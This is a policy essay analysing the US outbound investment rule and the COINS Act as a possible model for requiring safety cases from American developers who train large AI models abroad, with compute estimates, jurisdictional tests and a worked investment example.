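# The US outbound investment rule as a model for safety duties on AI training abroad

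## Training abroad and the origin of the outbound investment rule

The US outbound investment rule is a Treasury Department regulation, in force since January 2, 2025. It bars Americans and American companies from some investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum and artificial intelligence (AI) firms and requires them to report others. Because the rule governs what Americans do abroad, it could be a model for a law on AI training. Several researchers have proposed that AI developers should have to show that a large training run is safe before it starts. If one country adopts this requirement, a developer can avoid it by training the model in a foreign data center and bringing the finished model home as a computer file. A requirement that also applied to the developer's training abroad, as the outbound rule applies to Americans' investments abroad, could close that gap.

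Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes training runs as far less dependent on location than answering users' queries, which is faster from a nearby facility. Other countries compete for data centers with abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centers there for frontier AI (the most advanced models).

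Some developers have already moved training for legal reasons. Alibaba and ByteDance sent training jobs for their latest language models to Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot's summary of Financial Times reporting. Foreign-owned data centers there gave them access to Nvidia chips while keeping them within the letter of US export rules. Techzine, drawing on the same reporting, says this offshore training has increased steadily since April 2025, when Washington further restricted chip sales to China. The episode is good evidence that large developers can train abroad, but weaker evidence that a safety rule would drive them there. These companies went abroad for chips they could hardly get at home, while a developer facing a safety review would be escaping only cost and delay.

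American developers may also have less freedom to leave. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could, and probably would, stop a leading company from emigrating by blocking chip exports and freezing transactions. The essay mainly concerns a company trying to escape US control altogether, although it expects a backlash against gradual moves too. A company that keeps its headquarters and bank accounts in the United States and rents computing power in the Gulf for a few months is much less alarming, and the US government has promoted data centers there. So training a model offshore remains a plausible response to a strict domestic rule even if Redwood Research is right about emigration.

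### Training runs and training compute

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, computers feed the model data and adjust the parameters to improve its output. A training run is this process from start to finish. For the largest models, it uses many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

Training compute is the total number of operations the chips perform during a training run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. One Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Regulators like the measure partly because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, and a duty to show safety in advance would require such an estimate.

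Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to arrive at the total. One starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) splits the 6 into about 2 operations per parameter and token in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about 4 in the backward pass, when the computer works out how each parameter should change.

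The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large runs and gives ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, as a worked example. ImageGPT's developers reported roughly 2,500 chip-days on a processor with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilization of 30%, and 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

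Both formulas measure the same work, so each can be used to check the other. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training with little communication between machines, combines them to calculate how long a run will take, dividing 6 × parameters × tokens by the product of the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilization. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would take about 10^26 operations to train. On 100,000 A100 chips at 40% utilization, the run would last a little over three months.

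When a model is trained abroad, the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, and the data center's operator knows how many chips ran and for how long. Heim and Koessler point out that the operator could verify the compute total without revealing proprietary details. A home government with no inspectors on site would have to get its figures from the developer or the operator. The European Commission's guidelines for the EU AI Act accept a calculation from either set of figures if the developer keeps records of the method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

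The formulas give only rough estimates. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, lists complex architectures and the lack of standard methods among the difficulties. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training rewards the better ones, also requires a separate calculation. In the setup of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the model generates text in one forward pass (2 operations per parameter per token), a reference model evaluates it in another (2), and an ordinary training step follows (6). The total is about 10 operations per parameter per token, so a developer who applied the factor of 6 to this stage would undercount.

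### Safety cases

Proposals for how a developer would show that a run is safe usually call for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

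An objective can be a number. US reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years, and Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, would have regulators set similar limits for AI. Their illustrative figure for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. The developer would then have to argue that its work stays below the limit. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

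- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would prevent one.
- The system is trustworthy even though it could cause harm.
- Credible AI advisors judge the system safe, an argument meant for much more powerful systems.

Most of this work concerns the decision to release a model, but some proposals would apply the test earlier, at the development stage. *Taking control* (2023) would prohibit development above a threshold of computing power unless the developer offers affirmative evidence of safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes gradual steps. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. As risks rise, regulators might ask for a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might have to approve certain runs in advance, as they do rocket launches.

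A safety case written before training is limited because the model does not exist yet. Wasil and colleagues describe behavioral evidence from a model's outputs, cognitive evidence from its internal workings, and developmental evidence from the training process. Before a run, nobody can test the model's outputs or examine its internals, so the developer has to rely on its training plan, results from smaller or earlier models, and its own security and emergency arrangements. This favors starting with notification, which does not require a forecast of the model's capabilities. It also makes the location of the chips less important, because the developer's staff hold most of the material for a safety case. A government with authority over the developer could demand that material wherever the run takes place.

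### Place, person and product

Whether a government has that authority depends on what its rule applies to. A rule can apply to a place, covering whatever happens on a country's territory. Territorial rules are the easiest to enforce because officials can enter a building and shut it down. Data centers abroad are also subject to local law, and Brookings notes that host governments may have powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter operations. But companies can move the activity to another country. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which studies how companies might avoid the EU AI Act, cites a similar warning that platforms would respond to British internet regulation by moving their servers to countries with more lenient rules.

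Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that companies short of electricity are turning to training that spreads a single run over multiple data centers. If those data centers were in different countries, each government might see only part of the run, and that part might be too small to trigger its rule.

A rule that attaches to a person applies because of that person's nationality or legal status, wherever they act. *Executive Order 14105* (Biden, 2023), the order behind the outbound rule, defines a US person as any US citizen or permanent resident, any entity organized under US law, including its foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American company that trains a model in Malaysia is still a US person. If it sets up a Malaysian subsidiary to do the training, the definition alone does not cover the subsidiary, which is a separate entity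 organized under Malaysian law. The outbound rule therefore places duties on the American parent.

The person need not be the developer. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States to estimate how often the operator's nationality could bring a facility under foreign legal authority. It concludes that American operators give the United States leverage over computing power already installed abroad, which is too late to control by restricting exports of new chips. This leverage depends on an American company running the facility, and a developer could look for one run by a non-American company.

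Product rules apply when a model or its output enters a market. The EU AI Act works largely this way, covering providers established outside the EU when they intend their systems' output to be used inside it. Its recitals give preventing circumvention as a reason. A developer that still wants European customers therefore gains little by moving a training run abroad. But market access is an awkward basis for a duty that applies before training, because the developer may not have decided where to sell the model, or may keep it for internal use and never put a product on the market.

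A purely territorial US rule does not cover a training run that an American developer conducts abroad, and a US product rule might apply only after the training is over. A rule that applies to US persons wherever they act can cover the run while it is still being planned. The outbound investment rule is a recent example, and it explicitly covers AI.

### How the outbound rule came about

The rule grew out of a concern about what Chinese technology companies gain from American investors. In a February 2023 policy brief, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counted 167 US investors in 401 deals with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all investment deals in those companies. The 401 deals totaled $40.2 billion, 37% of what Chinese AI companies raised, although the data did not separate the Americans' share from that of their co-investors. About 91% of the 401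 deals were at venture capital stages, when a young company can benefit from an investor's coaching and contacts as well as its money.

Emily Weinstein, who co-wrote the brief, said in KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* that Chinese AI companies would find funding with or without Americans, and that an American backer's name recognition was worth more to them than the money. If she is right, restricting investment does little to reduce the capital available to Chinese AI companies, and the case for a restriction has to rest on the expertise, reputation and connections that come with the investment.

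Export controls govern goods, software and technology, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they do not regulate all transactions between American and foreign actors. An investor who introduces a Chinese startup to engineers and future funders may export nothing that requires a license. Some members of Congress had been interested in outbound investment since 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) recounts that lawmakers considered provisions on such investment for a 2018 law on foreign investment, but weakened or dropped them after business pressure and other policy objections, and tightened export controls instead.

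On August 9, 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14105, which declared a national emergency over the efforts of "countries of concern" to develop technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. Its annex named one such country, China, together with Hong Kong and Macau. The order listed intangible benefits that often accompany American investment, including managerial assistance, access to talent networks and enhanced standing. It directed the Treasury to write regulations prohibiting the most dangerous transactions and requiring notice of others.

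The Treasury asked for public comment on the same day and received 60 letters, many of them from business associations. It published a full draft in the summer of 2024 and received more than 40 further letters. The draft already used training compute, the measure that safety proposals rely on, to help decide which AI investments to prohibit and which to make reportable. The Treasury issued the final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, on October 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 2, 2025. Congress enacted a separate statute for outbound controls in December 2025.

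The Treasury wrote the outbound investment rule to protect US national security from the Chinese government's use of advanced technology against the United States. The rule does not require anyone to show that a model is safe, and its purpose does not cover an American company that trains its own model in the United Arab Emirates with no Chinese company involved. Using the rule's method for safety duties would mean adapting it, shifting the focus from whom Americans help to what they build.

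No one appears to have published a proposal to adapt the outbound investment rule into safety duties on AI training abroad. The nearest work is Massey's article *AI Foundation Models and National Security* (2025), which discusses both investment controls and the regulation of AI models. Massey recommends broader review of foreign investment in American AI startups and, separately, a new federal agency to regulate advanced models according to their national security risks. The agency would have authority over any foreign or domestic entity within US jurisdiction. Massey does not use the outbound rule's jurisdiction over US persons to extend the agency's authority to training runs abroad.

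## How the rule binds US persons

The outbound rule applies only when a US person makes a covered transaction involving a covered foreign person and the deal falls outside the rule's exceptions. A covered transaction is one of six kinds of investment. A covered foreign person is, broadly, a Chinese company engaged in an activity that the rule lists. That activity determines whether the US person must stay out of the deal or may go ahead but must report it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury codified the rule as Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and much of its substance is in the definitions.

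### The investor and the investment

The definition of a US person includes anyone in the United States, so a French fund manager who closes a deal from an office in San Francisco has the same duties as an American colleague. There are six kinds of covered transaction:

- Buying an equity interest, or a contingent equity interest such as debt that can convert into shares.
- Making a loan that carries rights typical of an equity investment, such as a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors.
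- Converting a contingent interest into equity, if the US person acquired the interest on or after January 2, 2025.
- Acquiring, leasing or developing operations, land or other assets in a country of concern, when this will create a covered foreign person or bring a Chinese person or company into a listed activity.
- Entering a joint venture, anywhere in the world, with a Chinese person or company to carry out a listed activity.
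- Buying a limited partner's stake in a foreign investment fund that is likely to invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies, if the fund then makes an investment that the rule would cover for a US person.

The rule covers these transactions only if the US person knows the relevant facts or could have learned them through reasonable inquiry. An ordinary commercial loan is not on the list, even if the borrower's shares secure it. However, a lender that forecloses and takes the shares may then be making a covered transaction. Convertible debt can count twice, once when the US person buys it and again when it converts to equity.

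Limited partners in an investment fund supply the money but do not choose the investments. When an American fund buys shares in a Chinese AI company, the duty falls on the fund, and the rule does not treat the limited partners as having bought the shares. A foreign fund may not be a US person, so the rule places a duty on the Americans who put money into it.

The provision on operations and assets bears most directly on training abroad. For example, an American developer may not create a subsidiary in Shanghai to train a model large enough for the prohibited tier in a leased data center there, because the subsidiary would be a Chinese entity developing a listed AI system. The rule therefore already stops American companies from training the largest models through new Chinese subsidiaries, although not for safety reasons. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the developer rents chips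 in Shanghai in its own name, because an American company is not ordinarily a Chinese person under the rule.

### Covered foreign persons

The definition of a covered foreign person starts with a wider category, a person of a country of concern. This category includes Chinese citizens and permanent residents, unless they are also citizens or permanent residents of the United States. It also includes the Chinese government, any entity it controls, and any entity that is organized under Chinese law or has its headquarters or principal place of business in China.

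A company based outside China is also a person of a country of concern if Chinese persons together hold at least 50% of its shares, votes or board power. A Singapore company would meet this test if a Chinese citizen owned 30% of it and a Shanghai company owned another 20%. The rule also applies the test one level further, to any company in which the Singapore company holds at least half.

A person of a country of concern becomes a covered foreign person by engaging in a listed activity anywhere in the world. A Chinese developer that trains its models in Malaysia is still covered, because the definition depends on where the company is based, where it is legally organized and who owns it, not on where its chips are. A duty on offshore training would also need to apply wherever the training takes place, but in this rule, location is disregarded in defining the foreign company in which an American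 invests.

A company that develops nothing itself can also be a covered foreign person if it has a stake, a board seat or contractual power in companies that engage in listed activities, and more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses comes from or goes through them. A holding company with annual revenue of $100 million would qualify if it drew $30 million from a Chinese chip designer and $25 million from a Chinese AI lab. The holding company need not be Chinese. Without this provision, an American could avoid the rule by investing in the holding company.

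### The AI activities on the list

The rule defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Software and equipment that run on such a system also count. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, so the rule narrows its coverage by intended use and training compute.

| AI system that the covered foreign person develops | Transaction |
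|---|---|
| Designed exclusively for, or intended by the developer for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, using mainly biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, but outside the prohibited tier | Notifiable |
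| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notifiable |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notifiable |

The prohibition's threshold for models trained on biological sequence data, such as the order of the units in DNA or proteins, is one-tenth of the threshold for general models. The prohibition also applies if a system is designed solely for military use or if its developer intends it for military use. Notice is enough if the system is designed for both military and civilian use and the developer does not intend the military use. When a system meets conditions in both tiers, the prohibition applies.

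A company "develops" a system when it engages in any stage before serial production, including design, substantive modification and the testing of prototypes. Building an application on another company's model does not count unless the builder also designs or substantially modifies the model. Fine-tuning another company's model, or training it a little more for a particular purpose, does not by itself trigger the rule if the company uses the result only internally and not commercially. This exception does not cover sensitive internal uses, such as military use or the control of robots.

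A notifiable transaction becomes prohibited if the covered foreign person, here the AI developer, appears on certain government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. An investor therefore has to check these lists as well as the size and purpose of the developer's models.

Chips and quantum technology have their own provisions. All of the listed quantum activities fall in the prohibited tier, while chip activities are split between the prohibited and notice tiers. The rule also prohibits investment in companies that develop, install or sell supercomputers above a stated performance. This may affect an investor in a Chinese data center even if the investor has no stake in the models trained there.

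In 2024, the U.S. Department of the Treasury considered a simpler rule that would have covered the whole AI sector regardless of how anyone would use the technology. It declined because the economic cost would have been significantly greater. It wrote that it wanted to leave out purely commercial and civilian systems with no potential consequences for national security. It also committed to reviewing the compute thresholds periodically.

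### Exceptions and exemptions

Most of the exceptions are for deals that give a Chinese company money but little other help from the American investor. A US person may buy publicly traded securities on any exchange and invest in mutual funds and other investment companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Derivatives qualify if they carry no right to the company's equity or assets. A limited partner's stake in a fund also qualifies if the partner commits no more than $2 million or obtains a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use the partner's money for prohibited or notifiable deals.

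These exceptions no longer apply if the investor gains rights beyond standard minority shareholder protections. The rule's examples of such protections include the power to block a sale of substantially all the company's assets and the right to buy more shares to avoid dilution, but not a board seat. According to McDermott's *OISP’s publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act*, Treasury guidance allows a bank underwriting a listed company's new shares to buy them if they are interchangeable with those already trading, but extra rights would still take the purchase outside the exception.

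Other exceptions let a US person buy out all the Chinese owners of a company, provided the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterward. Investors may honor binding capital commitments made before January 2, 2025, and employees may accept shares in a covered foreign person as part of their pay. An American parent can also keep supporting listed activities that its foreign subsidiary was carrying out before that date. It could therefore maintain an existing AI laboratory in Beijing, but could not start a new line of listed work there.

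The Treasury can also make exceptions for deals involving countries with comparable controls. It first designates a country, considering whether that country addresses similar risks from outbound investment. It must then determine that the country's measures are likely to deal adequately with the security concerns raised by a particular type of transaction. The Treasury must consult the State and Commerce Departments, and it can withdraw a designation later. A duty on training runs could make the same kind of exception for a country whose safety review the United States considers adequate, so that a developer would not have to satisfy two governments about one run.

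A US person can apply for a national interest exemption for a deal that fits no exception. The application must explain how the transaction would affect the national interest, and the Treasury may consider matters such as supply chains, defense production and American technological leadership. An exemption is valid only if a senior Treasury official signs it, and the Treasury can attach binding conditions. This is the only part of the rule that resembles a license, because the investor has to make a case in advance and wait for permission. A developer would have to do much the same under the stricter proposals for training runs, but its case would concern safety rather than the national interest.

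### Foreign subsidiaries and American executives

The rule places duties on a US parent for each of its controlled foreign entities. A foreign entity counts as controlled if a US person holds more than 50% of its voting interest or board votes. It also counts as controlled, whatever the size of the stake, if a US person is its general partner, its managing member or, for a fund, its investment adviser.

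Stakes held through other companies also count, and how they count depends on who controls the company in between. Suppose an American company owns 60% of a company in Ireland, which owns 40% of a company in Singapore. The Irish company is a subsidiary, so its whole 40% counts as the American company's. If the American company also holds 15% of the Singapore company directly, its total is 55% and the Singapore company is a controlled foreign entity. If the American company owned only 50% of the Irish company, it would count a proportionate share of the 40% stake, or 20%. Its total would then be 35%, and it would not control the Singapore company by this test.

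The American parent has to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent its controlled foreign entity from making a transaction that the rule would prohibit for a US person. In judging whether the parent did enough, the U.S. Department of the Treasury considers whether it had:

- a compliance agreement with the entity;
- governance or shareholder rights, and a record of using them;
- regular training and internal reporting;
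- documented internal controls;
- a process for testing or auditing those controls.

A parent does not automatically breach the rule when its subsidiary makes a prohibited deal, because the duty covers only the parent's own efforts to prevent it. The duty is stricter for notifiable deals, since the parent must file a notice of each one its controlled foreign entity makes. A law on AI training could use both approaches to cover training runs by a developer's foreign subsidiaries.

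The rule also covers Americans who work for foreign companies that no US person controls. A US person with authority over a foreign company's decisions may not use that authority to direct or approve a transaction that would be prohibited for a US person. An American director of a French fund can comply by taking no part in the decision, the documents or the negotiations. The fund may then make the investment without violating the rule.

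### What a notice contains

A US person must notify the Treasury electronically within 30 days after completing a notifiable transaction. The notice describes the investor, the company and the deal, including its value, its commercial rationale and the resulting stake and board seats. It also identifies the listed activity and any known uses and users of the company's technology. The investor's chief executive or another authorized person must certify that the information is accurate and complete. If some information is unavailable, the investor must explain why and describe the attempt to get it.

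An investor who learns only after closing that a deal was prohibited or notifiable must report it within 30 days of learning this. Reporting does not prevent the Treasury from finding that the investor should have known sooner. Anyone who files a notice must keep a copy and the supporting documents for ten years, and must correct material errors within 30 days of learning of them.

The Treasury does not have to approve a notifiable deal. It may ask questions or request documents, but the investor may receive only an electronic acknowledgment. The notice is meant to show the government where American money is going and to inform later policy. It can arrive a month after closing, so if a training duty copied this timing, the government would learn about a run that had already ended. An investor may file early and update the notice after closing, but the rule does not require it.

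The rule has produced fewer notices than the Treasury expected. In 2024 the Treasury estimated that it would receive about 318 a year, each taking 50 to 90 hours to prepare. The Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 in roughly the first 21 months, less than a fifth of that pace. Investors may have avoided Chinese AI and chip companies, or the estimate may have been too high. Some may also have failed to report, and the Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that were potentially prohibited or that nobody notified. The count is poor evidence of how well people comply with such a reporting duty, because any of these explanations could account for it.

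### An 8% stake in a Chinese lab

Suppose an American venture capital fund wants to buy 8% of a private AI lab in Beijing. The lab is designing a model that it plans to train with 2 × 10^25 operations, and the fund's managers have seen the plan. With 15 trillion training tokens, the model would have about 220 billion parameters, based on the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token.

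The fund is a US person because it is a partnership organized in Delaware. Buying shares is a covered transaction, however small the stake. The lab is a person of a country of concern because it has its headquarters in China. The exception for publicly traded securities does not apply because the lab's shares do not trade publicly, and no other exception applies.

The remaining question is whether the lab engages in a listed activity before it starts the run. The rule's definition of "develop" includes design, and its definition of knowledge extends to facts substantially certain or highly likely to occur. Together these suggest that the lab is already developing a system above the 10^25 threshold. The fund could reply that a buyer of shares must know the lab "is" a covered foreign person at the time, whereas the joint venture provision expressly includes activities the venture "plans" to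 undertake. It could add that the threshold refers to a system that "is trained" with a certain amount of compute, and this system has not yet been trained.

The broader reading is more persuasive when the lab has begun design work, which the rule counts as development, than when it has only a budget and a goal. On that reading, the purchase is a prohibited transaction, and the fund would need a national interest exemption because filing a notice would not make the purchase lawful.

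Now suppose the planned run will use 5 × 10^24 operations and everything else is the same. At 15 trillion tokens, the model would have about 56 billion parameters. The run is half the threshold for prohibition and 50 times the threshold for notice, so the fund can buy the shares but must report the purchase within 30 days.

The purchase could still be prohibited even with the smaller run. If the lab trained the model mainly on biological sequences, 5 × 10^24 operations would be five times the relevant threshold. The purchase would also be prohibited if the model were intended for military use or the lab were on the Entity List. If the lab enlarged the run to 2 × 10^25 operations after the purchase, the rule's text would not require the fund to sell its existing shares, but buying more would be a prohibited transaction.

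If the lab were instead a listed company and the fund bought its 8% stake on the stock exchange, both purchases would be lawful without notice, provided the fund gained no special rights. This would be true even though the lab and its models were the same. Under the rule, compute matters only once the investment has met all the other conditions. A duty on training runs would therefore need a different starting point, the training run itself.

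### What the COINS Act changes

Congress gave outbound investment controls their own statute in the annual defense authorization law, which took effect on December 18, 2025. The statute is called the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the act's main purpose is to stop the program from depending entirely on executive orders. Investors' duties did not change immediately, because Congress gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 13, 2027, to issue regulations. Those regulations are to amend or replace parts of the 2024 rule as necessary, according to a clause quoted by the law firm Covington (2025).

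The Act extends the list of countries beyond China. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) lists the additions as Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, for as long as the Maduro regime remained in power, Venezuela. The Act also adds high-performance computing and hypersonic systems, which fly at five times the speed of sound or faster, to the list of technologies, which already included chips, AI and quantum technology. *Newsroom America*'s *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) reports from the Treasury's announcement that the Treasury can add other technologies after consulting congressional committees and inviting public comment.

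The Act largely keeps the existing exceptions and the power to exempt deals in the national interest. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) describes a new advisory opinion process for investors unsure how the regulations apply, though the law firm expects it to be narrow. Congress authorized up to $150 million for the program, but the Treasury at the time requested less than $10 million and seven new civilian staff. The law lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026).

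The Treasury proposed regulations on October 22, 2026, as a new Part 851. The largest change for AI is that they would remove the tiers. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the proposal would prohibit investment in a covered foreign person that develops any "super intelligence system", the Trump administration's term for an AI system of any kind. Both versions of the 8% purchase from the private Beijing lab would then be prohibited. The proposal is close to the sector-wide approach that the Treasury rejected as too costly in 2024.

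Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which it says makes it hard to identify advanced models by any single measure. A duty on training runs could hardly adopt the Treasury's solution. The United States can give up investment in every Chinese AI developer, but a law requiring a safety case for every AI system would apply to many harmless ones. The 2024 rule, with its compute tiers, is therefore the more useful model for such a duty, even if the Treasury replaces it.

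The proposal would also extend the rule to more companies and people. A foreign company would count as Chinese if a Chinese person had the power to direct its management, by contract or otherwise. The rule would also consider where a company mainly does business, in addition to where its managers are. Rhodium Group connects these changes to Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved its legal home to Singapore. The Treasury had struggled to justify its review of American firm Benchmark Capital's investment in the company. American executives of foreign companies would have to personally notify the Treasury of notifiable deals they knowingly direct. The current rule covers only the prohibited deals they direct.

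The proposed rule would add biotechnology to the prohibited tier, along with otherwise notifiable deals with companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*). It would cover China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but not Venezuela, according to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

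As of early December 2026, these regulations are still a proposal. The Treasury is accepting public comments until December 7 and will set an effective date when it issues the final version, which is due by March 13, 2027. The changes would not be retroactive. Until they take effect, the 2024 rule and its compute thresholds remain in force.

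## The case for extending the rule's method to training runs

A safety requirement that applies only inside the United States gives developers a reason to train elsewhere. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, describes the regulator in a purely domestic system as having direct legal authority only inside its territory. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that mobile firms may respond to data center taxes by shifting their training to places with lower taxes unless countries coordinate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that cloud computing companies help enforce AI rules, recommends harmonizing those rules internationally so that developers gain less by moving.

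Harmonization requires agreement among many governments, including some that compete for data centers. The outbound rule's method would let the United States act alone. The duty would apply to the American developer wherever it trains, so a run in Malaysia would face the same safety review as one in Texas. Under the rule's definition of a US person, a developer could escape the duty only by changing its nationality and who controls its subsidiaries, which is much harder than renting chips abroad.

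### Acting without foreign governments

The United States could impose the duty without another government's consent. An American developer's executives and training plans are mostly within reach of US law, and the outbound rule already lets the Treasury demand reports under oath and subpoena documents about the transactions it covers.

Other ways of influencing training abroad depend more on the host country. Yi and colleagues rank authority over American data center operators as perhaps the second most far-reaching US tool for influencing AI development abroad, after chip export controls, but they expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host countries. This authority also does not cover non-American operators, which run 52% by value of the data centers Yi and colleagues reviewed. A duty on the developer would still apply if an American company trained its model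 in one of those facilities.

The argument is weaker for checking what the developer submits. US officials cannot enter a data center in Abu Dhabi without permission, and the host government could forbid the operator from handing over its records. The United States could act alone to require a safety case, but it might need help to confirm that the run matched the plan.

### Compliance and cost

Supporters could also argue that companies already have systems for complying with the outbound rule, but the evidence for this is mixed. The U.S. Department of the Treasury has received roughly 100 notices, which came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, and individual investors and entrepreneurs. Few of these train large models, so most of the experience is in finance. Wiseman and Tang quote Jason Chipman, a lawyer at WilmerHale, as expecting the Treasury's proposed replacement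 to require "more substantial compliance programs", but those programs would also mainly screen investments.

Investors have also found the rule difficult. Covington reports that their greatest problem in the first 11 months was that they could not get the Treasury to resolve questions of interpretation. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* notes that compliance can require extensive due diligence. Much of that work is investigating another company's owners and technology, which a developer planning its own run would not have to do. A rule for training runs could more usefully borrow the legal text, especially its tests for deciding when an American parent is responsible for a foreign subsidiary.

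A Commerce Department proposal (Federal Register, 2024) is better evidence that AI developers could comply. It would have required US persons, including the foreign branches of American companies, to file quarterly reports on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Commerce would then have sent questions about the run, the security of the model's parameters and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

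In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it identified as building large models, so developers had some practice with such questions. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, while the Treasury's original estimate for notices under the outbound rule was about 16,000 to 29,000 hours. Commerce expected the number of companies to rise as the technology advanced, but the program would be modest even with several times as many.

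President Trump revoked the executive order behind the Commerce proposal in January 2025, but the proposal is still the closest precedent for a training-run duty based on US personhood. It differs from the outbound rule in two ways. It only required information, so a company could start its run without waiting for a reply. Its definition of a US person also included foreign branches but did not mention foreign subsidiaries, which the outbound rule covers through their American parents.

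The outbound rule's two tiers could also limit the burden of a stricter system. Developers would have to give notice of moderately large runs, but only the largest would need a safety case. The burden would depend on where Congress or the regulator set the thresholds.

### The rule rewritten clause by clause

The terms in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Part of the rule | For investments | For training runs |
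|---|---|---|
| US person | American citizens, residents and companies, and anyone in the United States | The same |
| Covered transaction | Six kinds of investment | Starting, funding or controlling a covered run |
| Country of concern | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | Any place outside the United States |
| Notifiable tier | A report, usually after closing | Advance notice with a safety plan |
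| Prohibited tier | A ban, with rare exemptions | A ban until the regulator accepts a safety case |
| Controlled foreign entity | The parent reports or tries to prevent the subsidiary's deals | The parent files for the subsidiary's runs |
| American executives of foreign companies | They may not direct a prohibited deal | They may not direct a run that lacks a required safety case |
| Comparable-country exception | Relies on another country's investment controls | Relies on another country's safety review |

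Starting a run is the simplest of the three covered acts. The coverage of funding needs a limit, because anyone who buys shares in a foreign AI company helps pay for its training. The outbound rule leaves out ordinary loans and most purchases of listed shares. An adapted rule could similarly cover only money committed to a particular run, or money that buys rights over the resulting model.

The adapted rule could keep the existing test for control, which is more than 50% of votes or board power. By that test, an American company with exactly half of a joint venture in Saudi Arabia would not control it. The outbound rule covers joint ventures separately, whatever the size of the American share, and a training rule would need a similar provision.

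A training rule would also have to define a training run, which the outbound rule does not do. The Commerce proposal defines one as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. Under this definition, a developer would have to include reinforcement learning in its compute total. If a developer split a run between two subsidiaries to stay below a threshold, a version of the outbound rule's ban on evasion could apply.

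The outbound rule uses "country of concern" to identify a government that threatens US security. A training rule that replaced the phrase with any place outside the United States would address a danger that comes from the model, and location would matter only because domestic law may not apply abroad. The change therefore makes sense only alongside an equivalent domestic requirement. Without one, a developer would need a safety case for a run in London but not for an identical run in Texas, and could avoid the duty by moving the run to the United States. Congress could prevent this mismatch by imposing a single duty on US persons wherever they train, the approach Commerce took in its reporting proposal.

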